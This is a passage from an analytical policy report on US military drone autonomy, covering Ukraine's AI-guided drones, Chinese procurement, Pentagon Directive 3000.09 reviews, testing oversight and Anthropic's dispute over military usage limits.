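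Lobbying and local jobs explain less of this request than of the Global Hawk's rescue. Anduril lobbied on both defence bills for fiscal 2027, but there is no public evidence that it or any other company asked for the DAWG money. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, was a guest at Hegseth's September speech and will help direct a Pentagon project on the future of warfare, but the speech came five months after the request. If contractors had been the main force behind the request, Congress would probably have offered DAWG more than the $1 billion in the ordinary budget.

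Without the administration's push for a much larger defence budget, the Pentagon would probably still have spent more on autonomy, but nowhere near four times as much. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that DAWG planned to buy heavily in the first years and then scale back, keeping production lines active without making too many drones. If Congress ever provides the $53.6 billion, local jobs could start to matter politically, because those production lines would employ voters.

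## Would military need alone have produced as much autonomy?

The Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion before it had a full plan for spending it, but even an oversized request can address a real military need. Ukraine is the best place to check whether that need exists, because its soldiers use drones every day against an enemy that jams them, and American politics has little influence on which drones they choose. If they choose autonomous drones, the United States might have bought much of its own military autonomy without any lobbying.

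### How jamming rewards autonomy

The most common attack drone in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that carries explosives. Its pilot steers it by radio while watching video from its camera through goggles. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, which drowns out the pilot's commands, the video or both.

The pilot's link to the drone tends to fail near the target, when the pilot most needs it. By then the drone is far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammers, so the pilot's signal is faint and the interference is strong. When the drone dives, a hill or the curve of the Earth can also block the signal. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes his six months as a volunteer on an FPV team. He arrived excited and left "a bit disillusioned", partly because the drones were so easy to jam.

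The "last mile" modules on sale in Ukraine use terminal guidance to deal with jamming. Once the pilot has picked a target on the screen, the software tracks it across video frames and steers towards it.

Jammers can also block or fake the satellite signals that drones use to navigate. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes the defence ministry's solution for longer flights, in which software works out where the drone is by comparing roads, rivers and other landmarks seen by its camera with stored satellite images. Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, writes in the Carnegie Endowment study *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) that this method suits high-flying aircraft much better than FPVs, which fly close to the ground and see little that matches a satellite image.

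Steckler takes his hit rates from CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. With AI assistance, the share of drones that reach their targets rises from roughly 10–20% to around 70–80%, though the strikes remain imprecise. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine's drones* (2025) reports a related claim by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study and used to advise the Ukrainian government. She said that units could often use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. Her drone counts probably aren't independent confirmation of the hit rates, because at a 12% hit rate it takes about eight drones on average to reach a target, and at 75% it takes fewer than two.

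An earlier estimate suggests a smaller gain. According to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*, a Ukrainian official told Reuters that hit rates for manually controlled drones had fallen to 30–50%, and predicted a rate of 80% with AI guidance.

The difference matters because guidance costs money. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian start-up, sells its modules for $300 each. Suppose that a drone costs $500 without one. The module then raises the price by a factor of 1.6, so it saves money only if the hit rate rises by more than that:

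- If the hit rate goes from 15% to 75%, the cost of each hit falls from about $3,300 to about $1,070.
- If it goes from 50% to 80%, the cost of each hit stays at $1,000.

So the module is a bargain where jamming is heavy but may be pointless where it is light. This leaves out the pilots' time and the risk they run with each extra launch, both of which favour guidance. It also ignores the main alternative, a drone controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. Steckler reports that Ukraine increasingly uses these drones. But no practical cable reaches a supply convoy 150 kilometres behind the front, so the military need for autonomy is greater at long range.

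### How much of Ukraine's fleet is autonomous?

AI-guided attacks have quickly become common. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for FPV drones and 2026 for longer-range drones. In September 2026, the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. The ministry gave no starting number, so the total could still be modest. It also said that units use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to strike targets.

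One of these is the Hornet, an attack drone with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Ukraine used over 10,000 of them in three months (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Steckler puts Ukraine's use of all drones at roughly 9,000 a day, or more than 800,000 in three months, so Hornets would be just over 1% of the total. The share of drones with AI guidance must be higher, because many FPVs have it too.

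The Hornet's maker belongs to a group of companies backed by Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission on AI. Other American drones had early failures in Ukraine, but the Hornet shows that a seller with excellent political connections can also have a good product.

Almost none of Ukraine's drone fleet is autonomous in a strong sense. Steckler found that every uncrewed system in Ukraine still needs at least one pilot, and that most FPVs are only as effective as the person flying them. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025, which would make little sense if its drones didn't need them. CSIS concluded that nobody has fielded a drone that can be given a goal and do everything else itself, from planning the route to choosing how to strike. Russia's V2U has come closest. The head of The Fourth Law has called the state of drone swarming "overstated", a judgment made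 more credible by the company's commercial interest in promoting autonomy.

Ukraine's new interceptor drones are more automated than most. In June 2026 the defence minister announced that one had automated 95% of the work of shooting down Russia's Shahed attack drones, according to hromadske's *Ukraine successfully tested an autonomous drone interceptor for Shaheds*. An operator still selects the Shahed and orders the attack, so the interceptor is semi-autonomous by the Pentagon's definitions, as is an FPV drone that locks onto a tank its pilot has picked. Ukraine's experience is therefore strong evidence of a need for guidance that survives jamming, but weak evidence of a need for weapons that choose their own targets.

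### How Ukraine buys it

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system. It now takes as little as two weeks, Steckler reports. The government's innovation agency, Brave1, connects developers with the armed forces and organises trials.

In a September 2026 trial, Brave1 and the defence ministry gave seven companies the same task. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, find a moving armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Six companies managed this in at least two of three attempts, and the ministry recommended all six for purchase. Six approved suppliers give units a choice and make it harder for any one company to lock them in.

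The trial was quick and clear, but not very demanding, because a drone that hits only half the time has an even chance of passing. The ministry's account also doesn't mention jamming, although jamming is the main reason to buy the modules.

Combat is the harder test, and Ukraine ties some of its buying to the results. Army Technology (2026) reports that drone units earn points for kills. They can spend the points on drones and other equipment in Brave1's online marketplace, so a unit that has seen a product fail can order a different one. "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it," a soldier told Steckler. American squadrons that disliked their drones did not have this option.

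Ukraine's system has its own biases. Points favour kills that a drone can film over less visible work, such as keeping a road open. The government, which claimed 819,737 drone strikes in 2025, also has reasons to publicise success. Military need did not always lead to quick adoption either. The analyst Olena Kryzhanivska told Steckler that senior Ukrainian officials at first resisted both FPVs and fibre-optic drones because they seemed crude, and gave way under demand from the front line.

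Russia's choices are another clue, because its arms industry and government differ greatly from Ukraine's and America's. According to the Institute for the Study of War (2025), both Russia and Ukraine have increasingly worked on drones with machine vision since at least mid-2023. The two countries copy each other, but they copy what works. American forces would very likely have bought some machine-vision guidance even if Anduril had never hired a lobbyist.

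### What China's army is asking for

American officials more often justify autonomy by pointing to China, which the United States may one day have to fight. China publishes much less than the United States about what it buys. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has tried to learn more from procurement notices that China's military posts online to attract bids.

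*China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related notices from 2023 and 2024. The requests include software to help commanders choose targets, tools to find American ships and submarines, and systems for making and detecting deepfakes. One was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

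The total is less alarming than it sounds, partly because CSET counted anything that might support AI or autonomy, including virtual reality equipment and data storage. Most of the notices it studied in detail had small budgets, often with deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments rather than large orders. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons, but China may still be buying them, because the researchers couldn't see classified notices and largely left requests for autonomous vehicles to a later study. They also couldn't tell which projects produced anything that worked.

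Other CSET work gives some direct evidence about autonomy. CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* estimated that 1.9% of the Chinese military's public contracts from April to November 2020 involved AI or autonomy, and listed navigation and target recognition for autonomous vehicles among the main uses. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China is "prototyping AI capabilities that can pilot unmanned combat vehicles" (quoted in Hiebert (2026), *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*).

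These studies give the Pentagon good reason to take Chinese military AI seriously, but they don't show how many autonomous drones it should buy. If China gets better at finding ships, for example, the US Navy may need decoys more than attack drones. Probasco and colleagues recommend deception and other ways to defeat Chinese sensors, along with faster American procurement.

Chinese procurement has its own incentives. Many notices require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes the newest firms. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that state-owned companies and research institutions with long ties to the military still lead in winning AI contracts. Chinese orders may therefore reflect who has connections as much as American orders do.

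### Why America bought piloted drones

The best-known American drones before 2022 were the Predator and Reaper, which were remotely piloted. If military need and lobbying both favoured autonomy, one would expect the United States to have bought a lot of it by then. In *The Hand Behind Unmanned* (2025), Schneider and Macdonald use interviews and documents going back decades to try to explain why it didn't.

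The two political scientists first reject two simpler explanations. One is that forces buy whatever technology makes possible. That can't explain why the United States bought remotely piloted aircraft instead of more long-range missiles, why it did so little to improve its mines, or why the Air Force, a service run by pilots, led the way. The other is that more money produces more unmanned weapons, which doesn't explain why the money went to some kinds and not others.

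One explanation for the growth of US military autonomy relies on two beliefs. The first is that technology changes war in sudden leaps, and that the country which moves first wins. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, spread this idea among officers who later rose to senior posts. This belief favoured sensors and precise long-range weapons for use against a major power. The second belief, which grew after Vietnam, is that the American public won't tolerate casualties. It favoured aircraft that kept the pilot out of danger, and it became the stronger influence after the attacks of September 2001.

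Each service then judged new weapons by its sense of its own purpose. According to Schneider and Macdonald, these service identities obstructed unmanned weapons more than any argument about the weapons' capabilities did. The resulting arsenal suited the war on terrorism but not a war like Ukraine's, which uses up cheap drones in huge numbers.

Military autonomy hasn't advanced steadily. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that flew towards the reported position of Soviet ships and searched a wide area for them. The defence analyst Paul Scharre explains on Schneider and Macdonald's podcast that the ships would have moved by the time the missile arrived, so it had considerable freedom in finding a target. The Navy retired it in the 1990s. The later Reaper drone leaves the choice of target entirely to its crew.

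Reviewers admire the book's research but doubt parts of the argument. Studies in Intelligence (2026), the CIA's own journal, objects that it almost ignores the CIA, which did much to develop and use the Predator. Because the book says so little about the CIA, it doesn't test its theory about identity on an agency that has no fighter pilots and no tradition of air combat to protect. If the CIA took to drones more readily than the Air Force did, that would support the theory, and if it didn't, the theory would be in doubt.

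Rhodes, in a review of *The Hand Behind Unmanned* for the Australian Army's research centre, thinks that Schneider and Macdonald underrate operational demand. Commanders wanted the Predator's ability to watch a place for longer than crewed aircraft could. Strategic Studies Quarterly's review makes the related complaint that the book gives the leading role to beliefs and the people who promoted them, even though in its own account those people's success often depended on wars.

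Military need may even explain why the Predator and Reaper had so little autonomy. The Taliban had no serious means of jamming a satellite link, so a crew in Nevada could nearly always control the aircraft. Letting it choose targets would have solved no problem and added a risk of killing the wrong people. This explanation works well until about the mid-2010s, when the Pentagon began to plan seriously for war with China and Russia, both of which can jam. After that, culture explains more of why autonomy remained limited.

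### The Navy's bomber that became a tanker

The Navy held back after the technology had worked in the X-47B, an experimental jet that Northrop Grumman built. In July 2013 the jet landed autonomously on the aircraft carrier *George H.W. Bush*, one of the hardest tasks in aviation. In April 2015 it became the first uncrewed aircraft to refuel autonomously in flight. It had room for bombs but never carried any.

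The Navy planned to follow the X-47B demonstrator with an operational aircraft for surveillance and strike, but spent years arguing about what the aircraft should do. The Navy's draft requirements favoured long surveillance flights in lightly defended airspace. John McCain, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Randy Forbes, who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power, wanted a stealthy bomber that could get through strong defences. In its February 2016 budget request, the Pentagon instead turned the programme into a tanker, the MQ-25, whose main job is to refuel crewed fighters. Boeing won the contract in August 2018.

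The Navy had a real shortage to fix when it chose a robot tanker over a stealthy robot bomber. It was using F/A-18 fighters to refuel other F/A-18s, which wore out the aircraft and left fewer for combat. A tanker was also cheaper and less risky to develop. Naval aviators may also have been protecting their own jobs, since a robot bomber would have competed with the F-35, while a robot tanker makes the F-35 more useful.

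Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true. But the case shows that American politics does not always push towards more autonomy. Two powerful members of Congress wanted the more ambitious aircraft, and several large contractors would gladly have built it, but the Navy still got the MQ-25, a tanker that uses a good deal of autonomy to fly but none to choose what to attack.

### What still slows adoption

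Steckler sorts the obstacles to military AI into eight groups: technical, cultural, bureaucratic, political and industrial problems, plus testing, integration into units and human oversight. His list doesn't distinguish obstacles that come from people's incentives from those that would remain even if everyone in the Pentagon wanted autonomy.

A small drone can't carry a large computer or the battery to run it. Steckler reports that the best object-detection software that fits on such devices performs roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions, and that software able to reason about what it sees is still far too slow for combat. Enemies also use decoys, smoke and camouflage to fool the cameras. Larger aircraft have room for better computers and sensors, so he expects an arsenal of many cheap piloted drones and far fewer large autonomous ones.

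Culture explains a failure that Steckler witnessed. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired drones with Apache attack helicopters, which its commander said raised the mission success rate from 80% to as much as 95%. From 2014, the Army tried to repeat this by giving Apache squadrons the Shadow, an older surveillance drone that took a long time to launch and couldn't fly in some weather the helicopters could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army still kept the arrangement until 2025, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

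Steckler served in one of these squadrons, which the Army named the best aviation battalion of 2021, partly for its persistence with the Shadow. Officers earned praise for making the programme look successful and had no good way to report that it wasn't. The Army also resisted a larger role for drones. Michael Lundy, the general in charge of its aviation centre, said of unmanned systems in 2016, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

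The Army spent years on the Shadow, a drone that its users didn't want, while neglecting kinds that might have served them better, so the Shadow squadrons can't be explained simply by too much or too little enthusiasm for drones.

Even an urgent request from commanders may not produce a weapon quickly. One such request in 2011 led the Navy to order a new version of the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter. The new version first flew in 2013, but the Navy didn't clear it for operations until 2019, and decided to get rid of it in 2024.

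Congress can also slow new projects by asking for details that nobody has yet. Jack Shanahan, the general who first ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told Steckler that he left a meeting with House appropriators feeling as if someone had "punched [him] in the face for 30 minutes". They wanted him to justify his request line by line, but he needed room to experiment. Their demand is also understandable, given how few details the Pentagon later offered about DAWG.

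Lack of trust is another obstacle. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces in Yemen, the captain of an American warship postponed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The decision was probably sensible, given the lack of training and rules for the new system.

Steckler thinks a total war with a country like China would remove most of these barriers, though not the technical ones or the shortage of factories. Ukraine's experience supports his view, since approving a drone there once took up to two years and now takes weeks, but the United States has had no such emergency.

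### Which autonomy, and from whom?

Military need alone would probably have led American forces to adopt drone interceptors and guidance that survives jamming. Russia and Ukraine both turned to machine vision without American procurement politics. Need alone might have produced this guidance sooner, because several incentives that delayed it, such as loyalty to crewed aircraft and rewards for persistence, were American. It is much less clear that need alone would have led to a request for $54.6 billion in a single year.

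The effect of incentives is easier to see in the choice of product. When the Replicator programme sought cheap autonomous drones, it had no budget of its own, so it had to use the services' money and contracts, and a committee from the services chose the drones. Most of those delivered were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had already struggled in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Some of the price gap is unavoidable, because American law restricts Chinese parts and American factory workers earn about ten times as much as Ukrainian ones. But the Switchblade was also the kind of product the services already knew how to buy.

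In the first phase of an open Pentagon contest for small drones, with more than $1 billion in contracts at stake, a Ukrainian company and its British partner scored 99.3 out of 100, over ten points ahead of anyone else. Their drone trails a fibre-optic cable, so it needs much less autonomy. The result shows that a buyer who starts by defining the task may end up with less autonomy than one who starts by choosing a technology. It doesn't prove that cable beats AI guidance in combat, because the contest scored drones on things like ease of use and speed of production.

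Companies don't always need political influence to win contracts, either. SpektreWorks, which may have as few as fifteen employees and has no known venture capital, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were using it in combat against Iran less than a year later. Even a small company can sell to the Pentagon quickly when commanders want a simple weapon and someone has already shown that it works.

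These cases suggest that incentives influence which autonomous systems the military buys, from whom, and after how much testing more than they influence whether it buys any. Bad choices can still have serious consequences. For example, a brigade that needs a drone can end up with the wrong one because a committee found it easy to order.

Emil Michael's remark in June 2026 about sacrificing expensive weapons for cheap autonomous ones suggests a way to judge how much more autonomy the Pentagon needs. *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that he compared the choice to "balancing any budget" and admitted that without the reconciliation money the Pentagon would buy fewer autonomous systems and move more slowly. If the Pentagon does give up crewed aircraft or ships to buy drones, that will be better evidence of need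 than any speech, because officials will have chosen drones over something else they wanted. The House's extra money for helicopters suggests that Congress may not let them.

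## Which safety requirements must an autonomous system meet before it is bought and fielded?

The Pentagon's own rules, mainly Directive 3000.09, require certain checks before soldiers use an autonomous weapon. For the brigade's jam-resistant drone, the amount of checking depends mostly on who picks the target. The drone must go through ordinary testing and a legal review even if the pilot picks the target, and it usually also needs approval from some of the Pentagon's most senior officials if it picks the target itself.

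### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the Department of Defense directive, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. This applies to new weapons and to existing ones that a modification makes autonomous, so the Army can't avoid review by adding target-searching software to a drone it already owns. An approved weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or the enemy's likely countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer fits.

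Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to act autonomously;
- supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on deployment;
- autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming.

The last three may target only equipment, not people. The directive doesn't cover mines, cyber weapons or unarmed drones at all.

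The exemptions for defensive weapons are easy to justify. An incoming missile may leave no time for anyone to approve a shot, and guns like the Phalanx have been able to fire without approval for decades. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to justify because it depends on intended use, so it can cover a drone like the Altius. A commander who used such a drone autonomously without approval would break the directive, but the hardware wouldn't prevent it.

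A programme office in a hurry thus has a reason to describe its drone as semi-autonomous, although the directive calls for a written record of why a weapon is exempt. A working group of officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch wanted more clarity about who decides whether a review is needed.

### What the reviewers check

The two reviews cover similar ground, but the first examines designs and plans, while the second looks for results.

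| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The same, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research |
| Human judgement | The design leaves room for it | Training, controls and doctrine have demonstrated it |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance, including against enemy action |
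| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for new risks |
| Corrections | – | Tests have shown that the software can be reprogrammed quickly |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

At the first review, officials must also verify that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get instructions from the operator.

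The directive's best-known requirement, "appropriate levels of human judgment", does not require manual control of the weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when, where and why to use a weapon that then picks its own targets. The directive allows weapons with no human in the loop if they pass review, although NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Pentagon has described it as keeping a human operator "in the loop".

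The first review can also come late, because it is required only before formal development, which begins after a preliminary design review or, for major programmes, at an equivalent milestone. Breaking Defense reported that early science and technology work is not covered. The directive requires both reviews when the Pentagon will both develop and field a weapon. If a company develops a drone with its own money, as Anduril does, the Pentagon may have to review it only before fielding. By then the company may have built a factory, and the officials who wanted the drone will be impatient to get it.

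### The waiver, and what Congress learns

In cases of "urgent military need", any one of the four officials who take part in the senior reviews can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for waivers. Under a waiver, the service must still follow the directive's general testing rules and meet its separate duty to conduct a legal review, but on paper it is left to judge its own weapon.

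The defence policy act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver under its directive on autonomous weapons, the Congressional Research Service reports. An earlier act gives the Pentagon 30 days to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive and explain it. The Pentagon must also report to Congress each year on approved and deployed autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. None of these laws lets a committee block a waiver, though members who object can try to cut the weapon's funding.

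The public knows very little about how the reviews work in practice. In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon created them, no weapon was known to have gone through one. Asked about this in January 2023, an official told campaigners he couldn't comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch. Later that year, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) described months of questions that produced no clearer answer. Perhaps every weapon was semi-autonomous or otherwise exempt, or some reviews were secret. Either way, outsiders can't tell whether the process has ever stopped a weapon or made one safer.

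### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The 2012 directive stated that testing, training and doctrine would "ensure" that these weapons worked as expected in realistic conditions. The policy section of the 2023 version states that these measures will "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon called the changes in the new version "relatively minor". The 2023 section on testing still uses "ensure", so the old standard partly remains.

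Human Rights Watch agreed that the revised directive did not radically change the policy, but considered the policy an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The phrase "sufficient confidence" is worrying to anyone with that view because it lets the Pentagon decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive's glossary is similarly flexible. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives.

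The newer wording better reflects what tests can prove. Suppose the Army wants to be 95% confident that a drone attacks the wrong target less than 1% of the time. It would need about 300 trials in a row without a mistake, since a drone with a 1% error rate would have roughly a 5% chance of completing them all without one. Each company had three attempts in Ukraine's September test, and even three clean trials couldn't rule out a 60% failure rate with the same confidence. The trials would also have to resemble combat, and the results might not hold after a substantial software update.

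No test programme can strictly "ensure" safety, so the important question is how much confidence the Pentagon demands. The directive gives no figure, but it tells the under secretary for research to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Publishing a threshold would be a much stronger safeguard than restoring the word "ensure".

### Would the weapon be legal?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires countries that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would forbid the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies when a country studies, develops, buys or adopts one.

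The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, so Article 36 doesn't bind it as treaty law. The Pentagon has nonetheless required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, before the protocol existed. The Department of Defense directive requires these reviews for purchases and modifications of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The reviews must cover all applicable domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

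Lawyers reviewing a new weapon ask whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, whether soldiers can aim it at a military target, and whether a treaty bans it. They don't decide in advance whether each future strike will be lawful. The second question is easy to answer for a rifle because the soldier does the aiming, but for a drone that chooses its own targets, the answer depends on how well its software tells a tank from a tractor, and under what conditions. Lawyers can't work that out from the drone's specification, so their review is only as reliable as the test results behind it. An approval based on trials in a desert may not be reliable for use in a town.

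Countries don't have to publish their Article 36 reviews, and the directive doesn't require the Pentagon to publish its own. A company can therefore truthfully advertise that its drone passed legal review without outsiders learning what conditions the lawyers attached.

### Principles and worksheets

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the directive now repeats. AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Reliable" means that a system has well-defined uses and that testing covers those uses throughout its life. "Governable" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. "Equitable" is less specific, so a programme manager must decide what to measure before testing a drone against it.

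The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys from commercial technology firms, tried to solve this problem in 2021 with guidelines that turned the principles into worksheets for planning, developing and deploying an AI system. The worksheets covered, for example, how the buyer would measure success, where the data came from, who might be harmed, and how users would go back to the old system if the new one failed. A good plan for going back would help a brigade whose drones stop working after an update.

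DIU reviewed its experience in 2022 and found that vendors had left out basic details about their systems and that the Pentagon lacked the people and tools to check what vendors told it. This is serious because DIU had chosen to use the guidelines and knew the technology better than most military buyers. An office less interested in the worksheets would probably have got even less from them.

The guidelines applied to DIU's own projects and never became a general condition of Pentagon contracts. In 2023 the Pentagon's AI office drew on them for a larger, voluntary toolkit. Political support for this work has since weakened. In January 2026 a Pentagon order set a new policy on AI suppliers and, according to the Arms Control Association, implied a reassessment of earlier restraints. The White House memorandum of June 2026 rescinded the previous administration's national security memorandum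 on AI and its associated guidance. The five principles still have some force because the 2023 directive requires reviewers to check AI weapons against them.

### Who does the testing?

The services test most of their own weapons, and their testers work for the same leaders who want to buy those weapons. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to provide a more independent judgement. The director approves test plans for the largest programmes and reports to Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon works. By law, a major programme can't move to full production until it has completed operational testing and the director has submitted that report.

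This office wrote the critical reports on the Predator and the Global Hawk Block 30. Neither report stopped the purchases, but each gave Congress an assessment from people who weren't trying to sell or save the aircraft. The office is less likely to examine the brigade's drone, which is too cheap to count as a major programme.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 people to 46 and end its contractor support. The Pentagon said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that the law didn't require, and that these slowed the delivery of weapons. It expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

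This argument has some merit, since the services have their own test organisations and a second set of evaluators can add months without finding anything new. But the office oversaw 268 programmes, and the cut raised its workload from about three programmes per person to almost six, before counting the lost contractors, who had done much of the technical analysis. The administration has since proposed cutting the office's budget by two-thirds for fiscal 2027, the Arms Control Association reports. Removing duplication could explain a smaller office, but it is harder to see how one with half the staff and a third of the money could examine AI weapons more rigorously, as expected under the directive.

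The claim that the staff cut and the proposed budget will let more faulty weapons through is still a prediction. It may take years to test, because there will be no report to compare with the combat record of a weapon the office never examined.

### How the checks weaken

Under a deadline, a program is more likely to run fewer trials or put off fixing a fault until after delivery than to cancel a test outright. This pressure is visible in the plan for the Autonomous Warfare Command, whose approved mission is to "rapidly build and sustain" cost-effective unmanned systems. The plan's milestones include dates for creating robotics careers and discussing new buying powers with Congress, but none of those that Vincent lists concerns testing. The special authority over testing in the Senate's version could make the same leaders responsible for both speed and safety.

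Speed has had documented effects on priorities and staffing, but it is not yet known whether it will lead the command to field unsafe drones. The command might use its authority to build better test ranges, and Ukraine has shown that quick trials can be useful.

Prototype contracts weaken the checks because an other transaction agreement contains many of the usual protections only if an official negotiates them. If nobody asked for access to the software and test records at the start, the Army may have to bargain for them later, when it already depends on the supplier. The Department of Defense directive's testing rules still apply however the Pentagon buys a weapon, and calling a fielded drone a prototype doesn't exempt it from review.

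Access matters because the directive calls for technology and data sources that military staff can understand and audit. Suppose the brigade's drone learned to recognise vehicles from images that its maker won't share. Army testers can still fly it and count the hits, but they can't see that hardly any of the images showed snow, so they may not think to test it in winter. DIU's review documented gaps in information like this. It is reasonable to predict that such gaps will cause wrong strikes, although public evidence that one caused a particular strike would be very hard to find.

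Frequent updates make these problems worse. The directive requires further checks after initial operational testing, to confirm that software changes haven't damaged critical safety features. Automated tests could handle most updates, even at the two-week pace Anduril claims, and the directive recommends simulation where feasible. But if the company holds the data, its own engineers may be the only people who can tell which updates need new flight tests.

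### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, which could change any of these rules, including the exemptions. The Pentagon must then review the directive every year. In its memorandum, the White House told agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also required rigorous testing and systems that people can monitor and correct. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI, and called for an AI test range if Congress funds it.

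In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, asked whether 90 days was long enough to analyze the risks to American troops. He also warned that if an autonomous weapon killed allied civilians, the host country might close its bases to American forces, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a weapon into causing such deaths. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he also asked whether DAWG had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

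Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) was already more pessimistic in March, taking the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits on military use as a sign that the department was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The rejection is evidence of the Pentagon's attitude to a supplier's rules, but only indirect evidence of how it will apply its own.

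Congress could make the safeguards harder to remove. The Senate committee's draft of the defence policy act would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association. Weapons would have to let operators intervene or take manual control, and would have to keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses in one place. This could eventually provide a record of how often these weapons go wrong, which is what the debate over testing most lacks. But the draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

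The House committee's draft would extend the directive to mission planning, which could cover some of the targeting software that the 2023 text leaves out. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Both drafts would create more work for testers, and the Senate's would give much of it to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office would have to do it with half its former staff unless Congress also restores its funding.

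## Can a supplier restrict how the military uses its AI?

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive the safeguards in Directive 3000.09. A supplier can try to add limits by making them a condition of sale. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, did this for two uses. The Pentagon tolerated both limits for about two years, then demanded that the company drop them. The company refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Claude from its supply chain.

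### Two limits, for different reasons

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and it made agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI the same year. The fullest account of what followed is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out facts that the two sides mostly don't dispute.

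Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic couldn't enforce these limits through the software or see what the military asked Claude to do, so it might never have learned of a breach. The Pentagon didn't treat the limits as a danger at first. While they were in force, its security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work.

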